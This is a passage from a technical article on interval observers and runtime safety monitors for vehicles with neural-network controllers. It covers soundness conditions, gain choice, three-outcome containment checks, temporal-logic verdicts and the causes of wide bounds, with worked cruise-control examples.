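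Much of this loss is avoidable. In the 2024 set-up, combining the ego speed and relative speed readings gives the lead car's speed to within 0.002 m/s. Dividing the difference between two successive values by the 0.1 s period gives the acceleration at the earlier moment to within 0.04 m/s². Carrying that forward one period gives an interval for the present acceleration about 1.06 m/s² wide, roughly a fifth as wide as the observer's. Almost all of this width comes from the lead driver's unknown command during that period.

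Xiang mentions a change of coordinates as a more general remedy. The engineer looks for combinations of state components for which the transformed $A-LC$ satisfies the sign condition, runs the observer on those combinations and converts the result back. This allows gains that violate the sign condition in the original coordinates, but converting a box back with the sign-splitting rule widens it again.

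Over a single period, the wide acceleration interval adds only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 m/s to the width of the lead car's next speed interval. It matters more when the monitor predicts several seconds ahead.

A different difficulty in Xiang's version is that the sensors measure the ego speed, the gap and the relative speed, but not where either car is on the road. If both cars were 100 m further along, every reading would be the same. The vector $p = (1,0,0,1,0,0)$ shifts both positions equally and satisfies $Ap=0$ and $Cp=0$. Therefore $(A-LC)\,p=0$ for any gain $L$, and uncertainty about this common position can never shrink.

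Xiang's convergence conditions require every such uncertainty to shrink, so they have no solution for the matrices as printed. The paper shows bounds that enclose the simulated positions, but it doesn't list the gains used to compute them. An engineer can easily avoid the problem by replacing the two positions in the state with the gap, since the spacing rule depends on the gap rather than the absolute positions. Lan and colleagues instead add a sensor for the ego car's position.

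### Bounding the nonlinear term

The update rules need bounds $\underline{g}$ and $\overline{g}$ on the nonlinear part of the physics, and Xiang assumes that suitable bounding functions exist. He doesn't need them in his cruise-control test, because the only nonlinear terms are squared speeds and the sensors measure both speeds without noise.

Lan and colleagues give a systematic construction, adapted from a verification method called OVERT. It first breaks the nonlinear function into elementary functions of one variable, such as a sine or a square, joined by addition and subtraction. It rewrites products and quotients as exponentials of sums of logarithms. It then encloses each elementary function between two piecewise-linear curves, called envelopes.

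To build the envelopes, the method divides the variable's interval into pieces. Where the function is convex (curving upwards, like x²), straight lines joining points on the curve lie above it and form the upper envelope, while tangents lie below it and form the lower one. Where the function is concave, the roles reverse. More pieces give tighter envelopes but more complicated formulas. For x², halving the length of the pieces cuts the largest error to a quarter.

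For example, suppose a car's speed $s$ lies between 19 and 21 m/s, and the monitor bounds $s^2$ using one linear piece. The upper envelope is the line joining the endpoints, $40s - 399$, and the lower envelope is the tangent at 20, $40s - 400$. The monitor takes the lowest value of the lower envelope and the highest value of the upper one, which gives [360, 441] for $s^2$. The true range is [361, 441].

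Physical knowledge can tighten the result. A tangent to $s^2$ can fall below zero even though $s^2$ is never negative, so Lan and colleagues replace any negative part of the lower envelope with zero. They illustrate this with a variable between −10 and 20.

The cruise-control example is a weak test of the construction. The cars never reverse, so the squared speed always rises with the speed, and squaring the interval's endpoints gives the exact range with less work. The drag coefficient is also so small that an interval 80 units wide for $s^2$ adds only 0.0008 m/s² to the width of the acceleration interval. Envelopes would be more useful for a term that rises and falls within the interval, such as the sine of a large steering angle.

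### Three ways to choose the gain

Many gains usually satisfy the soundness condition, so a design method also needs a criterion for choosing among them. Xiang uses one criterion, Lan and colleagues use another, and *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a third.

| | Xiang | Wang and colleagues | Lan and colleagues |
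|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Continuous | Continuous | Discrete |
| Unknowns with assumed bounds | Initial state, inputs | Initial state, inputs | Initial state, disturbance, measurement noise |
| Input to the network | State or measurement | State | Measurement and reference signals |
| Problem to solve for the gain | Linear program | Linear matrix inequality | Linear matrix inequality that minimises a bound on width |
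| Simulated vehicle | Cruise control | Lane keeping | Cruise control |

Xiang's method makes use of the fact that the errors are never negative. A weighted sum of all their components, with positive weights, therefore measures their total size. Call it $V$. His conditions ensure that

$$\dot V \le -\lambda V + \theta,$$

where $\lambda>0$ is a rate of decay and $\theta$ collects the uncertainty that keeps entering, for example through the lead car's command. $V$ shrinks exponentially until it is at most $\theta/\lambda$. Because $V$ is linear in the errors, all the conditions on the gain are linear too, and a linear program can find a solution even for a large model.

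Wang and colleagues deal with networks that take the state as input. They describe each activation function by the steepness of the line between any two points on its curve. For tanh this slope is always between 0 and 1. If $\Delta v$ is the difference between two inputs to a neuron and $\Delta\psi$ the resulting difference between its outputs, then

$$\Delta\psi\,(\Delta v - \Delta\psi) \ge 0.$$

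This is a quadratic constraint, and the method applies it to every neuron twice, once for the true network and its lower auxiliary network and once for the true network and the upper one. Combining the constraints with a quadratic measure of the error turns the search for a gain into a linear matrix inequality, a standard kind of convex problem. The inequality becomes large for large networks because each neuron adds rows. The slope range is also wider than many inputs require. For inputs between −2 and 2, the line from the origin to the tanh curve has a slope of at least 0.48, but the method has to use 0 as the lower bound because the observer must work for any input.

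The test vehicle is a car travelling at 30 m/s on a bend with a radius of 400 m. The four state components are its distance from the lane's centreline, its heading error and the rates of change of both. A tanh network with two hidden layers of five neurons sets the front wheel angle, which is limited to 30° either way. The bounds enclose all four components throughout the 10 s run.

This is an easy test for an observer. There is no measurement noise and the matrix $C$ is invertible, so a monitor could calculate the four components of the present state exactly from the four sensor readings, without needing an interval. The simulation confirms that the bounds hold, but a case with missing or noisy measurements would better test whether they are narrow enough.

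Lan and colleagues choose the gain to limit how much the various uncertainties widen the state interval. Let $\xi(t)$ be the list of the widths of the command, nonlinear, noise and disturbance intervals. The design minimises a number $\rho$ for which

$$\sum_t \|\delta x(t)\|^2 \;\le\; \rho \sum_t \|\xi(t)\|^2,$$

plus a term for the initial width, which the paper leaves out. Control engineers call $\sqrt{\rho}$ an H-infinity gain. It limits the typical width of the state interval in proportion to the typical size of the uncertainties.

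In the scalar case the best gain by this criterion is again $L=1$, with $\sqrt\rho = \sqrt2$. The two uncertainty widths are 0.1 and 0.2, so the criterion guarantees a long-run width of at most $\sqrt2\times\sqrt{0.1^2+0.2^2}\approx 0.32$, compared with an actual width of 0.30. For a vehicle the guarantee is weaker than it looks, because $\xi$ includes the command and nonlinear widths, which depend on the state width that the inequality is meant to limit.

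The soundness proof also requires $L^+$ and $L^-$ to be non-negative, but neither the 2023 nor the 2024 version of the optimisation problem includes this constraint. The two are separate unknowns, so the optimiser can choose $L^+=0.5$ and $L^-=-0.5$. The gain $L^+-L^-$ is then 1, as intended, but the noise allowance is zero because it depends on $L^++L^-$.

The gains printed in Lan's 2023 paper have this pattern, with entries of 0.5 and 0.45 in one part and −0.5 and −0.45 in the other. If the gains are as printed, the bounds make no allowance for measurement noise and so aren't guaranteed to hold. A simulation with noise of at most 0.001 might well not reveal the error. Adding two linear constraints would fix the design.

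### What the simulations show

The evidence for all three designs comes from simulations in which the bounds enclose the true trajectory. Xiang's cruise-control simulation covers 100 s and includes the unmeasured accelerations. Lan and colleagues add measurement noise to theirs.

The soundness proof implies that the bounds contain the true state, provided the simulated vehicle follows the same equations as the observer. Such a simulation can reveal a programming error or a missing condition in the theorem, but it can't show that the equations describe a real car or that real disturbances stay within the assumed limits.

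An engineer also can't judge from enclosure how useful the monitor would be, because even very wide bounds would pass the enclosure test. Neither Xiang nor Lan and colleagues report how often a safety check succeeds, which is the share of control periods in which the whole state interval lies inside the safe set.

Comparisons of interval width are more informative, but few exist. Lan's 2023 paper reports tighter intervals than Xiang's method on a discrete-time form of the two-state example. The sensors in that comparison measure both states, whereas Xiang's original example measured only one. The printed gains again omit the noise allowance, which would widen the intervals by about 0.02.

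More recent work aims to narrow the bounds by improving the model. *Distributed Adaptive Neural Interval Observers for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) describes a network of observers for a system with unknown nonlinear terms. The neural networks are part of the observers, not the controller, and their weights adapt during operation to compensate for the unknown terms. After an initial transient, the intervals are more than ten times narrower than those of the same observers without neural networks. A safety monitor can rely on these narrower intervals only if the observer also has a sound bound on the remaining error in the learned terms.

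Other recent interval methods do not use measurements. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) propagates lower and upper bounds forward from an initial box. This corresponds to an observer with $L=0$ and is suited to predicting states that have not been measured yet.

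## The containment check and what each outcome proves

The monitor checks safety by comparing the observer's bounds with the safe set. Let $X$ be the box that the bounds form at one moment, $x$ the true state and $S$ the safe set. The exact value of $x$ is unknown, but if the bounds are sound, $x$ lies in $X$.

### Three outcomes

If the whole box lies inside the safe set ($X \subseteq S$), the state is certified. The state $x$ is in $X$, and every state in $X$ is in $S$, so $x$ is in $S$.

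If the box and the safe set have no state in common ($X \cap S = \emptyset$), the vehicle is certainly outside the safe set, because its state $x$ is in $X$ and no state in $X$ is in $S$.

If the box contains both safe and unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, and $x$ may be safe or unsafe. The box is usually an over-approximation, so its unsafe part may consist entirely of states that the vehicle cannot be in.

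Both proofs only require the bounds to be sound, so loose bounds can make the check inconclusive but can't make a conclusive result wrong. Two monitors with sound bounds also can't reach opposite conclusions about the same state, even if they use different methods, because the true state lies in both boxes. If one monitor certifies the state and the other finds a definite violation, at least one of their assumptions is false.

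Lan and colleagues distinguish only two outcomes. They call a state safe if its interval lies inside the safe interval, and call its safety "undefined" otherwise. They say a failed check means either that the interval is too coarse or that the state really is unsafe. This is correct when the two intervals partially overlap. When they are disjoint, the state must be unsafe, because a sound interval contains the true state however coarse it is. For example, if the speed limit is 25 m/s, a sound speed interval of [26, 40] proves that the car is speeding, even though it gives a poor estimate of the speed.

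Testing for the disjoint case takes very little extra computation. Without this test, a monitor can't distinguish a car that is certainly too close from one whose bounds are merely too wide, and the two cases may call for different responses.

Lan and colleagues also apply their check to the state interval for the next control period and to the interval for the next sensor readings, with the same three possible outcomes. If the next period's state interval is disjoint from the safe set, the car will certainly be outside the safe set 0.1 s from now, provided the prediction's assumptions hold.

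### Testing safe sets of different shapes

The simplest safe set is itself a box, with separate limits on each state component. The state interval lies inside it if every lower bound is at least the lower limit and every upper bound is at most the upper limit. The two boxes are disjoint if the intervals for at least one component don't overlap.

Many other safe sets consist of linear constraints, $Hx \le g$, with one row of $H$ and one entry of $g$ for each constraint. The sign-splitting rule gives the largest value that each row can take over the box, so the containment check is

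$$H^+\overline{x} - H^-\underline{x} \;\le\; g.$$

Since the rule is exact for each row, the check passes whenever the box lies inside the safe set, and only then.

The spacing rule is a single constraint of this kind. With the state components in the order used earlier (position, speed and acceleration of the lead car, then of the ego car), it has

$$H = [-1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1,\ 1.4,\ 0], \qquad g = -10.$$

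For the starting box of the simulation, the left-hand side of the check is 11 + 1.4 × 21 − 49 = −8.6. This is greater than −10, so the monitor can't certify the state.

To check whether a violation is certain, the monitor computes the smallest value of each row, $H^+\underline{x} - H^-\overline{x}$. If any row's smallest value exceeds its bound in $g$, every state in the box violates that constraint. Here the smallest value is 9 + 1.4 × 19 − 51 = −15.4, which is below the bound of −10, so the result is inconclusive.

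With several constraints, the row-by-row test can miss a violation. Suppose a road has a minimum speed of 25 m/s as well as the spacing rule, and the bounds are 40 to 44 m for the gap and 20 to 26 m/s for the speed. Some states in the box satisfy the spacing rule, such as a 44 m gap at 20 m/s, and others satisfy the minimum speed. But the spacing rule requires a gap of at least 45 m at 25 m/s or more, so no state in the box satisfies both. A linear program can detect this by searching the box for a state that meets every constraint. If the solver proves that none exists, the violation is certain.

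For a convex safe set with curved edges, the monitor can test the corners of the box. Every point in a box is a weighted average of its corners, and a convex set contains all weighted averages of its points, so the whole box is in the set if all its corners are. For example, tyre grip might limit the combined braking and sideways acceleration to 8 m/s². If the braking is between 3 and 5 m/s² and the sideways acceleration is between 4 and 6 m/s², the combined acceleration is highest at the corner where both are largest, at $\sqrt{5^2+6^2} \approx 7.8$ m/s². This is below the limit, so the monitor can certify the state.

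A box with $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners, which is 64 for the cruise-control state but about a million for a state with 20 components. Unsafe corners don't prove a violation. If both accelerations lie between −7 and 7 m/s², all four corners exceed the limit, but the box also includes the state where both are zero and the car is neither braking nor turning.

The corner test isn't valid for non-convex sets, such as the free space around an obstacle. For example, suppose a circular obstacle with a radius of 2 m is centred on the origin, and the vehicle's position lies in [1, 3] × [−2, 2]. All four corners of this box are outside the circle, but the point (1, 0) is inside it.

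The monitor can handle such a set by describing it with a function $h$ that is non-negative for safe states and negative for unsafe ones, and bounding $h$ over the box. The lower bound limits how negative $h$ can be, so if it is at least zero, the state is certified safe. If the upper bound is negative, the vehicle is certainly outside the safe set. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) constructs these bounds by replacing every operation in the formula for $h$ with its interval version. The result is an inclusion function, which takes a box and returns an interval containing every value of $h$ on that box.

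One example is a circular obstacle with the function $h = p_1^2 + p_2^2 - 4$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two position coordinates. The square of $p_1$ lies in [1, 9] and the square of $p_2$ in [0, 4], so $h$ lies in [−3, 9] and the result is inconclusive. If the vehicle were further away, with $p_1$ between 2.5 and 3 m, $h$ would lie in [2.25, 9] and the monitor could certify the state.

Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds here. When its bounds are looser, an optimiser can minimise $h$ over the box instead, provided it returns a proven lower bound.

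### Why gap and speed need a joint check

Lan and colleagues check each state component separately against its own safe interval. This works for a speed limit but not directly for the spacing rule, because the required gap depends on the speed. The rule requires 38 m at 20 m/s and 52 m at 30 m/s, so a gap of 40 m is enough at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

An engineer could set separate limits on speed and gap that together guarantee that a car obeys the rule, such as a speed of at most 30 m/s and a gap of at least 52 m. But a car at 20 m/s with a 45 m gap would fail this check, even though its gap is 7 m larger than it needs to be. Alternatively, the check could accept every gap that is safe at some speed. Since 10 m is enough for a stationary car, this check would accept any gap of at least 10 m, even for a car travelling at 30 m/s.

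Separate intervals for the two positions are even less useful, because a lead position of 50 m is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, and both cars soon leave any fixed stretch of road.

Lan and colleagues' formula allows the safe intervals to change over time, so the monitor can avoid the problem by recomputing the smallest acceptable gap in each period from the current upper bound on the ego speed, as $1.4\,\overline{v} + 10$. The lower bound on the gap is at least this limit exactly when the lower bound on the margin is at least zero, so this check is equivalent to the joint check.

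To prove a violation, the monitor must use a different limit, computed from the lower speed bound. Suppose the gap is between 33 and 37 m and the speed is between 19 and 21 m/s. The limit at the highest speed is 39.4 m, and the whole gap interval lies below it. But at 19 m/s the rule requires only 36.6 m, so a gap of 37 m would be safe. A monitor that compared the gap only with the 39.4 m limit would wrongly report that a violation is certain.

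Lan and colleagues don't go into these details, and they don't specify a safe interval for any state component in their simulation.

### The margin in four situations

The joint check is easiest to follow using the margin, which is the gap minus the required gap. The margin has lower bound $\underline{m}$ and upper bound $\overline{m}$. The state is certified if $\underline{m} \ge 0$, and a violation is certain if $\overline{m} < 0$. The table applies this check to four situations. Its numbers are calculated from the parameters of Lan and colleagues' simulation and are not results from their paper. The true speed is 20 m/s throughout, and the second row assumes the sensor readings happen to be exact.

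| True gap (m) | Gap bounds (m) | Speed bounds (m/s) | Margin bounds (m) | True margin (m) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 to 42 | 19 to 21 | −1.4 to 5.4 | 2 | Inconclusive |
| 40 | 39.999 to 40.001 | 19.999 to 20.001 | 1.9976 to 2.0024 | 2 | Certified |
| 35 | 33 to 37 | 19 to 21 | −6.4 to 0.4 | −3 | Inconclusive |
| 33 | 31 to 35 | 19 to 21 | −8.4 to −1.6 | −5 | Certain violation |

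The first and third rows have the same outcome, although one car obeys the rule and the other breaks it. The first two rows describe the same car at the same moment, and only the bounds differ.

With the wide bounds, the margin interval extends 3.4 m to either side of the true margin. At 20 m/s, the monitor can therefore certify the car only if the gap is at least 41.4 m and prove a violation only if the gap is below 34.6 m. For gaps in between, the result is inconclusive.

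The bounds on the margin don't show which values between them are more likely, so the share of the interval below zero (21% in the first row, 94% in the third) can't be treated as the probability of a violation. In the third row, the true margin could be anywhere from −6.4 m to 0.4 m.

### When the unknown is the rest of the run

Computer scientists arrived at a similar three-way division from a different problem. In the field of runtime verification, a monitor checks a running system against a rule that may concern the whole run, such as "the car always keeps the required gap". Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, express such rules in linear temporal logic, which has operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". The logic describes runs that never end, whereas a monitor has seen only the part up to now. Bauer and colleagues therefore base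 the verdict on all possible continuations:

- true, if every continuation satisfies the rule;
- false, if no continuation satisfies it;
- inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

Bauer and colleagues give the example of a C++ program in which no thread may start until initialisation has finished. If a thread starts too early, the verdict is false. If initialisation finishes first, the verdict is true, whatever happens later. Until either happens, the verdict is inconclusive. They argue that a monitor with only two verdicts is misleading, because it can't show whether a rule already holds for good or could still be broken.

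They build the monitor from two automata, one that accepts the runs satisfying the rule and one that accepts the runs violating it. After each observation, the monitor checks which automata can still accept some continuation of the run. If only the first can, the verdict is true. If only the second can, it is false, and if both can, it is inconclusive. The monitor's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rule's formula, but almost all the monitors they built for a collection of common specification patterns had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

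The containment check has the same logical form as Bauer and colleagues' method. Each checks whether all, none or only some of a set of possibilities satisfy the rule. The possibilities are states in the box for the containment check and continuations of the run for Bauer and colleagues' method. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, covers both kinds of uncertainty with one definition, in which an observer knows that a property holds if it holds in every run compatible with the observations so far. Those runs can differ in their future or in past events that the observer couldn't see.

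Bollig proves that a verdict of true or false is permanent, because further observations can only remove possibilities. A containment verdict, by contrast, can change every 0.1 s, because each check concerns the state at a new moment. Each result remains valid for its own moment but doesn't carry over to the next.

If the rule is that the car always keeps the required gap, one certain violation makes it false for the whole trip. Even if every period so far is certified, the verdict on the trip stays inconclusive until the trip ends, because the car might still get too close later. That is no cause for concern, but an inconclusive containment check can be, because the car may already be too close.

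Some rules, such as "the car returns to its set speed again and again, forever", can never be settled by watching a run. After any finite trip, the car could still go on to satisfy the rule or break it, so the monitor's verdict would always be inconclusive. Bollig calls the beginning of a run "ugly" if no later observation can lead to a conclusive verdict.

The verdict on a compound rule doesn't always follow from the verdicts on its parts. At the start of a trip, "the car always keeps the gap" and "the car breaks the gap rule at some point" are both inconclusive, but one of them must be true, so the rule "one or the other" is already true. Bauer and colleagues' definition gives this answer because it is based on whole continuations of the trip. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) shows how to define the verdicts part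 by part, by assigning sets of run beginnings to each part of a formula instead of a single verdict. Its proofs were checked with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

Signal temporal logic extends these ideas to measured quantities. Its operators have time windows, such as "always during the next 5 s". It also assigns each rule a number called the robustness, which is positive when the run satisfies the rule and negative when the run violates it. For the spacing rule at a single moment, the robustness can be the margin. The robustness over a time window is then the smallest margin in the window for "always" and the largest for "eventually".

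In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) compute an interval for the robustness before the window ends. They treat the samples already received as exact and give each future sample its full possible range. Suppose the first two margins in a three-sample window are 2.0 and 1.6 m, and the third could be anything from −20 to 100 m. The robustness of "always" then lies between −20 and 1.6 m, which is inconclusive. If the second margin had been −0.3 m, the upper bound would be −0.3 m and the monitor could report a violation without waiting for the third sample.

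Early verdicts let an engineer stop a test simulation as soon as the result is certain. In most of Deshmukh and colleagues' experiments, this saved 10–20% of the simulation time, and the monitor added less than 1%.

### When the unknown is the present state

A monitor that treats past samples as exact can give a wrong verdict if the sensors are noisy. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* that almost all earlier algorithms for signal temporal logic treated sensor readings as the true values. A few methods instead use an interval for every sample.

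*Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (Visconti, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) does this for a network of more than 80 air-quality stations in Lombardy. A condition such as "nitrogen dioxide is below 400 µg/m³" gets the value 1 if the whole interval satisfies it, −1 if the whole interval violates it and 0 otherwise, as with the interval [380, 420].

Some of the stations' readings arrive late. Suppose a rule requires the level to fall below 400 at some point within three hours, and one reading is missing while all the others so far are above 400. If the monitor gives the missing reading its full possible range, the verdict is 0. When the reading arrives, the verdict becomes 1 if the interval is, say, [380, 395], and −1 if it is [402, 415]. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) also uses a third truth value for gaps in the monitor's knowledge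 of past events.

Baird and colleagues' interval signal temporal logic is the closest method to the containment check. It computes an interval for the robustness of a whole rule. The verdict is true if the interval contains no negative values, false if it contains only negative values, and undefined otherwise. This "undefined" verdict doesn't include the disjoint case, whereas Lan and colleagues' does.

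For "always", the robustness interval runs from the smallest lower bound in the window to the smallest upper bound. For "eventually", it runs from the largest lower bound to the largest upper bound. For example, suppose the margin intervals in three successive periods are [1.2, 1.8], [−0.1, 0.5] and [0.4, 1.0]. Then "always" has the interval [−0.1, 0.5] and is undefined, because the car may have been slightly too close in the second period. "Eventually" has the interval [1.2, 1.8] and is true.

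The soundness proof relies on the inclusion functions. Each step of the calculation returns an interval that contains the true result, so the final interval contains the true robustness. The true signal satisfies the rule if that interval has no negative values and violates it if the interval has only negative values. Baird and colleagues state that nothing follows from an undefined verdict.

The robustness interval can be wider than necessary when a rule combines several conditions. In the earlier example with a minimum speed, the spacing margin lies in [−6.4, 6] and the speed margin in [−5, 1]. The interval for "both conditions hold" is then [−6.4, 1]. Because this interval contains zero, the verdict is undefined, although the linear program proves that no state in the box satisfies both conditions.

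Baird and colleagues prove that the interval is exact if the rule has no negations, the interval for each condition is exact, and no condition's margin falls when a state component increases. The spacing rule meets the last requirement if the monitor records the ego speed and ego position with reversed signs. Adding the minimum-speed condition violates this requirement, because a higher speed reduces the spacing margin but increases the speed margin. Baird and colleagues also simulated a simple moving object without relying on this theorem. The interval was exact in 107 of 119 time steps and at most 10% too wide in 116. It took 0.0014 s to compute on average, compared with 0.015 s for the exact interval.

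They also tested the method on recorded data from a miniature blimp, allowing for measurement errors of ±0.020 m in each position and ±0.075 m/s in each velocity. Whenever the blimp was inside a square region, one rule required it to leave within 3 s and then stay outside for at least 2 s. The flight regularly violated the specification, which suggested that the controller needed redesigning. The calculation took 0.0073 s per time step, about twice as long as the same check without measurement error. That is well within a control period of 0.1 s, although a longer rule or a slower computer would increase the calculation time.

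Interval signal temporal logic can also handle uncertainty in the rule itself. Suppose an engineer knows only that the time gap should be between 1.3 and 1.5 s, perhaps because the brakes are worn. At 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m, both measured to within 0.001, the margin lies between about −0.003 and 4.002 m. This range includes zero, so the verdict is undefined even though the measurements are almost perfect. A later method, *pacSTL* (2025), builds on this logic and also gives a third verdict when a robustness interval spans zero.

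A monitor can face both kinds of uncertainty at once, with an unfinished run and an incomplete view of its past. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes a monitor with six outcomes, one of which means that the verdict is unknown but the monitor will never be able to confirm that the run satisfies the rule. Similarly, after one inconclusive containment check, the monitor can't confirm that the car kept the required gap throughout the trip unless later readings settle what happened at that moment. A later violation could still prove that the car didn't keep the gap.

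## Why a check is inconclusive and how to resolve it

Lan and colleagues give two explanations for a failed check, a coarse interval and an unsafe state. Both can apply at once, because a car can be too close while its bounds are wider than necessary. If a car is safe but very near the limit, the check may fail even with the narrowest bounds that the sensor readings allow, and then neither explanation applies. Whether more computation would help depends on how tightly the readings constrain the car's state.

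### What the readings allow

Let $K$ be the set of states consistent with all the readings so far and with the monitor's assumptions. A state is in $K$ if the vehicle could have reached it from a state in the starting box while producing every reading, with disturbances and noise within their assumed bounds.

The true state is always in $K$. Any other state in $K$ would fit the same readings, so no calculation can rule it out. A sound box must therefore contain all of $K$. The observer's box $X$ is usually larger than that, which leaves three possible causes of an inconclusive check:

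- All of $K$ is safe, but $X$ includes unsafe states. This is a computing problem, because a better calculation with the same readings would certify the state.
- $K$ contains both safe and unsafe states. This is an information problem, and no calculation can solve it.
- All of $K$ is unsafe, but $X$ includes safe states. This is a hidden violation, which a better calculation would reveal.

For example, suppose the ego car travels at exactly 20 m/s, so the required gap is 38 m. The lead car's position is between 48 and 50 m and the ego car's is between 9 and 11 m. These intervals put the gap between 37 and 41 m, so the check is inconclusive. Now suppose a radar measures the gap to within 0.5 m.

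| Radar reading (m) | Gaps consistent with the reading and the box (m) | Cause of the inconclusive check |
|---|---|---|
| 39.0 | 38.5 to 39.5 | Computing problem |
| 38.2 | 37.7 to 38.7 | Information problem |
| 37.3 | 37.0 to 37.8 | Hidden violation |

A monitor that checks only the two position intervals gets the same result in all three rows.

### Where the width comes from

For a linear rule, an engineer can work out how much each state component contributes to the width of the margin interval. In the starting box of the cruise-control simulation, this interval is 6.8 m wide. The two positions contribute 2 m each, and the ego speed contributes 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 m. Knowing the speed exactly would remove about 40% of the width.

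The component widths have several sources, most of which appear as terms in the observer's width equation.

| Source | Example | Kind of problem | What reduces the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial uncertainty | Positions uncertain by 1 m at the start | Information | More readings |
| Measurement noise | Radar error | Information | More readings, a better sensor |
| Disturbance | The lead driver's next command | Information | A wireless link to the lead car, a better vehicle model |
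| Network bounds | A command interval wider than the network's true range | Computing | Mixed-integer bounds, splitting, using the actual command |
| Nonlinear terms | Loose bounds on a squared speed | Computing | More linear pieces, splitting |
| Lost correlations | Separate intervals for the two positions | Computing | Storing the gap itself, richer set shapes |
| Wrapping effect | Repeatedly drawing a new box around a turning set | Computing | Richer set shapes, rotating coordinates |

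The sources also interact over time. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove a limit on how far interval bounds can drift from the true state when a method predicts without new readings. With some notation simplified, it is

$$E(t) \;\le\; e^{rt}E_0 + \frac{e^{rt}-1}{r}\,\bigl(\ell_u E_u + \ell_w E_w\bigr).$$

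Here $E_0$ is the initial error in the bounds, $E_u$ the error in the network bounds and $E_w$ the error in the disturbance bounds. The factors $\ell_u$ and $\ell_w$ measure how strongly commands and disturbances affect the state. The rate $r$ determines whether errors grow or shrink. If $r$ is 0.5 per second, the limit allows an initial error to grow about twelvefold in 5 s. If $r$ is −0.5 per second, the initial error's contribution falls to about 8% of its original size in the same time.

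The rate $r$ describes the equations for the bounds, so it can be positive even if the vehicle is stable. Network bounds that vary steeply with the state can also increase $r$. Tighter network bounds can therefore reduce both $E_u$ and the rate at which all errors grow.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, simulated a small wheeled robot with a monitor that switched to an obstacle-avoidance controller whenever the predicted set of states touched an obstacle. When they lengthened the prediction from 10 to 30 steps, the share of time under that controller rose from 27% to 32%. They name accumulated over-approximation as one possible cause of premature switching, but a longer prediction also reaches real obstacles sooner, so the increase doesn't measure over-approximation alone.

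### The wrapping effect

If a square turns by 45°, the smallest upright box around it is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the square. An algorithm that keeps only this box loses the square's orientation. When the box turns another 45°, the upright box around it is wider by another factor of $\sqrt2$.

*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) follows a square of width 0.1 through a full turn in eight 45° steps. The final box is $0.1 \times (\sqrt2)^8 = 1.6$ wide, although the square is back where it started and still 0.1 wide. Smaller steps make the problem worse. A 1° turn multiplies the width by only $\cos 1^\circ + \sin 1^\circ \approx 1.017$, but 360 of them multiply it by about 480.

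The same thing happens in systems that oscillate. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, studies a digital filter in which each new value is

$$x_n = 1.8\,x_{n-1} - 0.9\,x_{n-2} + \text{input}.$$

With an input that varies slightly, the true values swing up and down and settle near 14. The computed interval starts 0.1 wide, reaches 117 after 10 steps and about 320,000 after 20. The reason is that subtracting an interval adds its width, so the widths obey

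$$w_n = 1.8\,w_{n-1} + 0.9\,w_{n-2} + \text{input width}.$$

Each step multiplies the true errors by $A$ and the interval widths by $|A|$, the matrix of absolute values of $A$'s entries. The eigenvalues of $A$ have magnitude 0.95, so the true errors shrink toward zero. The largest eigenvalue of $|A|$ is 2.2, so the widths more than double at each step.

The interval observer described earlier avoids this runaway growth because its matrix $A-LC$ has no negative entries and therefore equals $|A-LC|$.

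Lohner's method, which Revol compares with several others, keeps the box in a coordinate frame that rotates with the set. In the rotating-square experiment of *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, an algorithm that used this kind of method covered the square with 85 small boxes at all nine times tested. Without the rotating frame, it needed more and more boxes over time. Yang and colleagues ran their robot simulations with POLAR-Express, a verification tool that uses a related technique. The tool stores error intervals together with the matrices that later act on them, and evaluates the result only at the end.

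Intersecting every predicted interval with the latest reading also limits wrapping, because a measured component then can't become wider than the noise interval. Wrapping is mainly a problem for unmeasured components and for predictions several steps ahead.

### Splitting the box

Splitting the box reduces the overestimate that arises when a formula uses the same variable more than once. Suppose a rule requires $x(1-x) \le 0.6$, and the monitor's interval for $x$ is [0, 1]. Both $x$ and $1-x$ then lie in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for the product. The check is inconclusive, even though the true range is [0, 0.25], which satisfies the rule.

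We can now split the box at 0.5. In the left half, $x$ is in [0, 0.5] and $1-x$ is in [0.5, 1], so the product is in [0, 0.5]. The right half gives the same interval. The true $x$ is in one of the halves, so the product is at most 0.5 and the check passes.

With an even number $n$ of equal pieces, the upper bound is $0.25 + 0.5/n$. Doubling the number of pieces halves the excess. The effect on the check depends on the rule:

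- For $x(1-x) \le 0.6$, two pieces are enough to certify the state.
- For $x(1-x) \le 0.2$, no number of pieces is enough. Values of $x$ between about 0.28 and 0.72 break the rule, and the monitor has no information that excludes them.
- For $x(1-x) \ge 0.3$, every $x$ breaks the rule, but the unsplit interval [0, 1] hides this. Sixteen pieces reduce the upper bound to 0.28 and prove the violation.

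Rewriting the formula can work better than splitting. The expression $0.25-(x-0.5)^2$ equals the original formula but uses $x$ only once, so interval arithmetic gives its exact range directly. Harapanahalli and colleagues demonstrate splitting in their interval toolbox with the expanded square $x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 + x_2^2$, where both variables lie in [−1, 1]. Cutting this two-dimensional box into 1,024 pieces raises the lower bound from −2 to about −0.24. The form $(x_1+x_2)^2$ gives the exact bound, 0, without splitting.

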